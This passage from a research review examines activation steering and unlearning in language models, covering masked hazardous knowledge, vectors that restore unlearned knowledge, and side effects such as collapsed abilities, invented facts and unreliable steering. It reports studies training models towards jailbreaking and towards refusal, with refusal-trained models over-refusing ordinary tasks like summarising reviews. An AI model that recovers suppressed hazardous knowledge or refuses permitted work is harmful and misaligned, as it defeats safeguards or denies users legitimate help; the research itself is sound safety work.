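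Retraining the weights does not guarantee removal either. *Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to shift its activations along a chosen vector whenever it read hazardous material. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 28.2% with a vector for truthfulness, and to 25.6% with a random one. A large enough shift can apparently block access to knowledge whatever its direction. Training the model to remove its activations' projection onto a random vector only reduced accuracy to 50.2%. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may only mask the knowledge.

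They also added and removed the truthfulness vector without retraining. This changed how truthfully the model answered but did not selectively reduce its hazardous knowledge. The result is weak evidence about suppression vectors in general, because a truthfulness vector does not represent hazardous knowledge.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why masking is so common. The part of a model that turns activations into words can become insensitive to a fact while the activations still encode it, so an output without the fact does not show that the fact is gone.

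Steering can reverse much of the effect of unlearning. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes vectors computed from the difference between a model's activations before and after unlearning, using only English questions. Injecting these vectors into unlearned models restored much of the knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove, across several models and unlearning methods. The researchers tuned the strength to recover as much knowledge as possible, so the result is a worst case for unlearning.

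## Side effects and failures of control

Most of the scores so far are averages for one concept on everyday requests. They do not measure what happens to a model's other abilities, how much the effect varies between requests, or which other traits change along with the concept.

### Losing other abilities

Hsu and colleagues steered models separately towards three tasks and tested them each time on all 11 tasks in their collection. The three target tasks were step-by-step arithmetic, refusing toxic requests, and answering harmful requests that the model would normally refuse (jailbreaking). The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over the 11 tasks and four models.

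| Target | Fixed extracted vector | CLAS | LoRA, rank 1 | DiReFT, rank 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step arithmetic | −8.0 | −3.1 | −3.0 | −6.9 |
| Refusing toxic requests | −5.4 | −13.4 | −19.6 | −27.3 |
| Jailbreaking | −2.4 | −8.7 | −58.9 | −53.0 |

These averages include the target task, so a gain there hides part of the loss elsewhere. For example, LoRA training towards refusal lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average by 21.7 points. The model gained 56 points on the target task, while its average on the other tasks fell by 29.5 points.

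Over-refusal is unlikely to explain the loss of almost 60 points on a safety-related task, because the jailbreaking data trained the models to comply. The example answers in that data contained only the opening line of a compliant reply. When Hsu and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B for a post about bribing a university official, the models with LoRA and DiReFT each wrote such a line and then repeated it over and over.

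One sample is not enough to establish what happened on every task, but the scores fit this explanation. With LoRA, accuracy fell to zero on school maths in all four models and on translation in three. The large average loss therefore comes from near-total collapse on many tasks rather than a moderate decline on all of them. The adapters also failed at jailbreaking itself, with neither scoring above 2%.

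Over-refusal is a more plausible explanation for the models trained to refuse toxic requests, where the example answer was "I can't help with that". With LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B lost 79 points on rewriting film reviews and 62 on summarising Reddit posts, but only 2 on school maths and 1 on programming. Reviews and personal posts are more likely than maths or programming problems to contain language that triggers a refusal. Hsu and colleagues note that some of these refusals may be desirable, such as declining to summarise adult content. However, over-refusal is a harder explanation to apply to the 65 points the model lost on answering ordinary requests in ornate vocabulary.

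A broad test can miss much of this damage, so developers need to test narrow tasks as well. The same model lost only 17 points on general instructions.

Fixing the direction in advance, as CLAS does, gave some protection. CLAS learned from the same truncated jailbreaking answers as LoRA, but it succeeded at jailbreaking 65 to 88% of the time and did far less damage on average. The protection was unreliable, though, and Llama-3.1-8B still lost 82 points on school maths.

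Raising the rank reduced the damage from refusal training but not from jailbreak training, where LoRA still lost an average of 58 points at rank 8. The obvious remedy would be to train on complete example answers, perhaps mixed with answers to ordinary tasks, but these experiments did not test it. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the data for narrow fine-tuning mostly removed the unwanted shift but sometimes weakened the intended behaviour.

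### Invented facts and repetition

Steering can also make the steered text itself less accurate. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested this with summaries, where the source text determines which statements are correct. Thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters summarised conversations, news articles and scientific papers. For each property to be controlled, the researchers computed a difference-in-means steering vector from 100 pairs of texts.

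The vectors controlled topic, sentiment and readability well, but strengths above about 2 substantially damaged the summaries. As strength increased, the models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events in a summary steered towards positive sentiment, and then repeated words associated with the vector. Steering sentiment led to more invented facts than steering readability, probably because a model can simplify a sentence without changing its facts but cannot always do the same when making bad news cheerful. The AxBench judge would miss many of these errors.

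Toxicity was harder to produce and usually appeared only at strengths above 2, when the summaries were already breaking down. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the models' safety training.

Adding a prompt for the same property helped because a weaker vector was then enough. On Gemma-3-12B, a vector at strength 0.5 with a prompt changed sentiment about as much as one at strength 1.5 without a prompt. At high strengths, however, the combination damaged summaries more than the vector alone did.

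Conditional steering skips a token if its activation is already further towards the target than that of the average positive training example. This reduced the damage but also weakened control, so it may offer little advantage over lowering the steering strength for every token.

### Why some inputs move the wrong way

A steering vector that works on average can still have the opposite effect on individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) measured how often this happens in Llama-2-7B-chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions that each test a different behaviour. It compared the scores the model gave to the two answers, with and without steering. If the answer showing the behaviour scores 1.0 higher than the other without steering but only 0.6 higher with it, the vector has weakened the model's preference for that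 answer, even though the model still prefers it.

Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, as Tan and colleagues had also found in 2024. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable. We might expect a vector unrelated to the behaviour to move the model the wrong way on about half the questions, so the least reliable vectors gave little control over the direction of change.

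Vectors computed from different samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99, so too little training data does not explain the problem. Changing the format of the training prompts produced vectors that differed much more, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but they all worked about equally well on average.

Agreement among the training examples did predict reliability. Each example gives a difference between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. For example, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0), which points in nearly the same direction as both. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) also average to (1, 0), but each is about 72 degrees away from it. Behaviours with scattered differences had smaller average effects and more questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

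Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture many behaviours, which the model may represent non-linearly. The scatter is only indirect evidence for this, because a set of questions that mixes several behaviours could also produce it.

Developers can check this agreement before steering to identify behaviours that are likely to be unreliable, but the check does not make those behaviours easier to steer. Braun and colleagues tested only one model and one kind of extracted vector. They expect the result to apply to trained BiPO vectors too, but did not test them.

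In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to explain why the same steering vector affects inputs differently. They assume that each input has an ideal displacement, the change to its activation that would produce a fluent answer expressing the concept. A shared steering vector lies partly along this displacement and partly perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part can strengthen the concept or work against it, depending on what else the input contains. They picture the displacement as the axis of a cylinder, where steering succeeds more easily on some sides of the axis than on others.

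They also prove that when there are more concepts than dimensions, the displacement alone does not determine which sides are favourable. Suppose gambling is (1, 0), money is (0, 1) and risk is (1, 1). A displacement of (1, 1) could mean more gambling and more money, or only more risk. These two mixtures could respond differently to the same steering vector.

To test the idea, Gao and colleagues steered Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B towards AxBench concepts. They estimated each input's displacement by comparing activations for the original prompt with those for a version that asked for the concept. Removing the perpendicular part of the steering vector kept answers coherent at higher strengths, but the concept then took more strength to appear.

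Inputs with similar displacements did not need similar strengths. The correlation between how similar two inputs' displacements were and how much their required strengths differed was −0.034, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the claim that the displacement does not predict the outcome, but an inaccurate estimate of the displacement or a noisy measure of when the concept appears could give the same result. The evidence that the perpendicular part matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for the cylinder.

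Gao and colleagues leave input-adaptive steering for future work. Removing the perpendicular part is impractical because it requires running the model on a prompt that asks for the concept, and a developer who has that prompt could use it instead of steering. CLAS comes closer to a remedy because it varies the steering strength with the input, but its higher average accuracy does not show how many inputs still move the wrong way.

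### Unintended traits

Steering can change an answer's tone or level of caution while leaving it fluent and on topic. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes across 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours included conciseness, showing initiative, disclosing uncertainty and detecting harmful intent.

They extracted a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 per model that changed their target behaviour as intended. They applied each vector to 96 prompts, ranging from coding questions to borderline harmful requests, at five strengths low enough to avoid broken text. A language model then rated every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

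Each vector significantly changed an average of 22 other behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, 32 in Gemma-3-12B and 33 in Qwen2.5-7B. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Most changes were small, but the largest on Gemma-3-4B exceeded one point.

The side effects were correlated, and a single pattern explained about 64% of their variation. Vectors that increased initiative and depth of explanation tended to reduce conciseness, and vice versa. Differences in answer length accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so length alone does not explain the pattern.

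Side effects between two behaviours can also depend on which one the developer steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite sign. In a separate test, *Beyond Multiple Choice* found that steering Qwen3-32B towards toxicity made its summaries more negative, while steering sentiment did not noticeably change toxicity.

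Because of this asymmetry, a low cosine between two steering vectors does not show that they will interfere little, though developers sometimes use it as a safety check. The cosine is the same in either order, so it cannot predict effects that have opposite signs in the two orders. In the tests by Ong and colleagues, the ordinary cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and a low cosine with the refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would leave refusal unchanged.

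The asymmetry can arise if the direction that produces a behaviour differs from the direction along which later layers detect it. Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and later layers detect thoroughness along (1, −1) and uncertainty along (1, 1). Steering towards thoroughness then raises uncertainty by 1, while steering towards uncertainty lowers thoroughness by 1. Making the steering vectors perpendicular would not prevent this interference, because they already are. Ong and colleagues cite work on personality traits in which making the vectors perpendicular did not remove it.

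Their own method forecasts side effects without steering the model. It trains a linear probe *r* for each behaviour at a later layer, and a matrix *W* that predicts that layer's activations from those at the steering layer. For a steering vector *v*, the predicted side effect is

(*Wv*)·*r*.

Both parts use only unsteered answers. For the effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. It predicted the size of the change less well. Ranking behaviours by how much other vectors had changed them identified the largest effects more accurately, but this ranking requires steering experiments.

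A developer can use the forecast to decide what to test, but it does not prevent the side effects. Any errors in the ratings also affect the forecast. A second language model's ratings agreed closely with the judge's, but human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of 15 behaviours. The study did not include trained vectors. The paired answers used for RePS might reduce unintended changes, but this has not been tested.

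### Steering several concepts at once

Steering vectors that work separately can be too strong when added together. For example, a developer might add one vector to make answers mention the Golden Gate Bridge, another to make them use simple words and a third to make them sound cheerful.

Suppose two steering vectors are perpendicular to each other and to the activation, and all three have the same length. Adding one vector produces an activation whose cosine similarity is 0.71 with both that vector and the original activation. Adding the second vector lowers both values to 0.58. After normalisation, each concept is weaker than it was alone, and later layers receive less of the original information. Scaling up both vectors would restore the concepts but reduce the original information further. Side effects that the vectors share can also add up.

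Neither steering nor LoRA has a well-established method for combining concepts. Ostermann and colleagues rate the evidence on combining steering interventions as mixed or too limited to judge, and they describe combining several LoRAs cleanly as an open challenge.

CLAS can apply opposite behaviours to different parts of one answer. It did this in the earlier test with negative and positive versions of a text, and Hsu and colleagues got similar results with simple and complex vocabulary and with long and short versions. The answers also kept the required data format, which large fixed factors often broke.

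This remedy works when two behaviours are opposites and belong in different places. But each test used only one direction per layer and changed the sign of its strength, so the tests did not show that a model can express two unrelated concepts, such as gambling and the Golden Gate Bridge, in the same sentence.

### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence on trained concepts comes from open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Steering requires access to a model's activations, which the companies behind the most capable models generally keep private, so outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on those models.

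Results from larger open models are mixed. *Beyond Multiple Choice* found that larger models were easier to steer and that their summaries stayed coherent at higher steering strengths. It suggests that the additional layers help the model absorb the change.

Hsu and colleagues found no such protection for other abilities. Training towards refusal with DiReFT lowered average accuracy by 55 points on Llama-3.1-70B, 22 on Llama-3.1-8B and 18 on Llama-3.2-1B. With LoRA, the losses were 34, 22 and 7 points. Both methods edited every layer, so the 70B model received more edits, and all the models used the same learning rate. These settings may have suited the largest model less well, so the comparison does not show that larger models are inherently more fragile. Even so, settings that are safe on a small model may not be safe on a large one.

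Larger models also make prompting a stronger alternative. In the summarisation tests, steering gave more control than prompting on small models, but the two were about equal on larger ones. Prompting had almost no effect on quality. To justify steering a frontier model, a developer would need to show that steering controls the output better than prompting does and that this advantage outweighs the damage. The tests would also need to cover longer tasks than these experiments did, because a fact invented early in a task could affect everything that follows.
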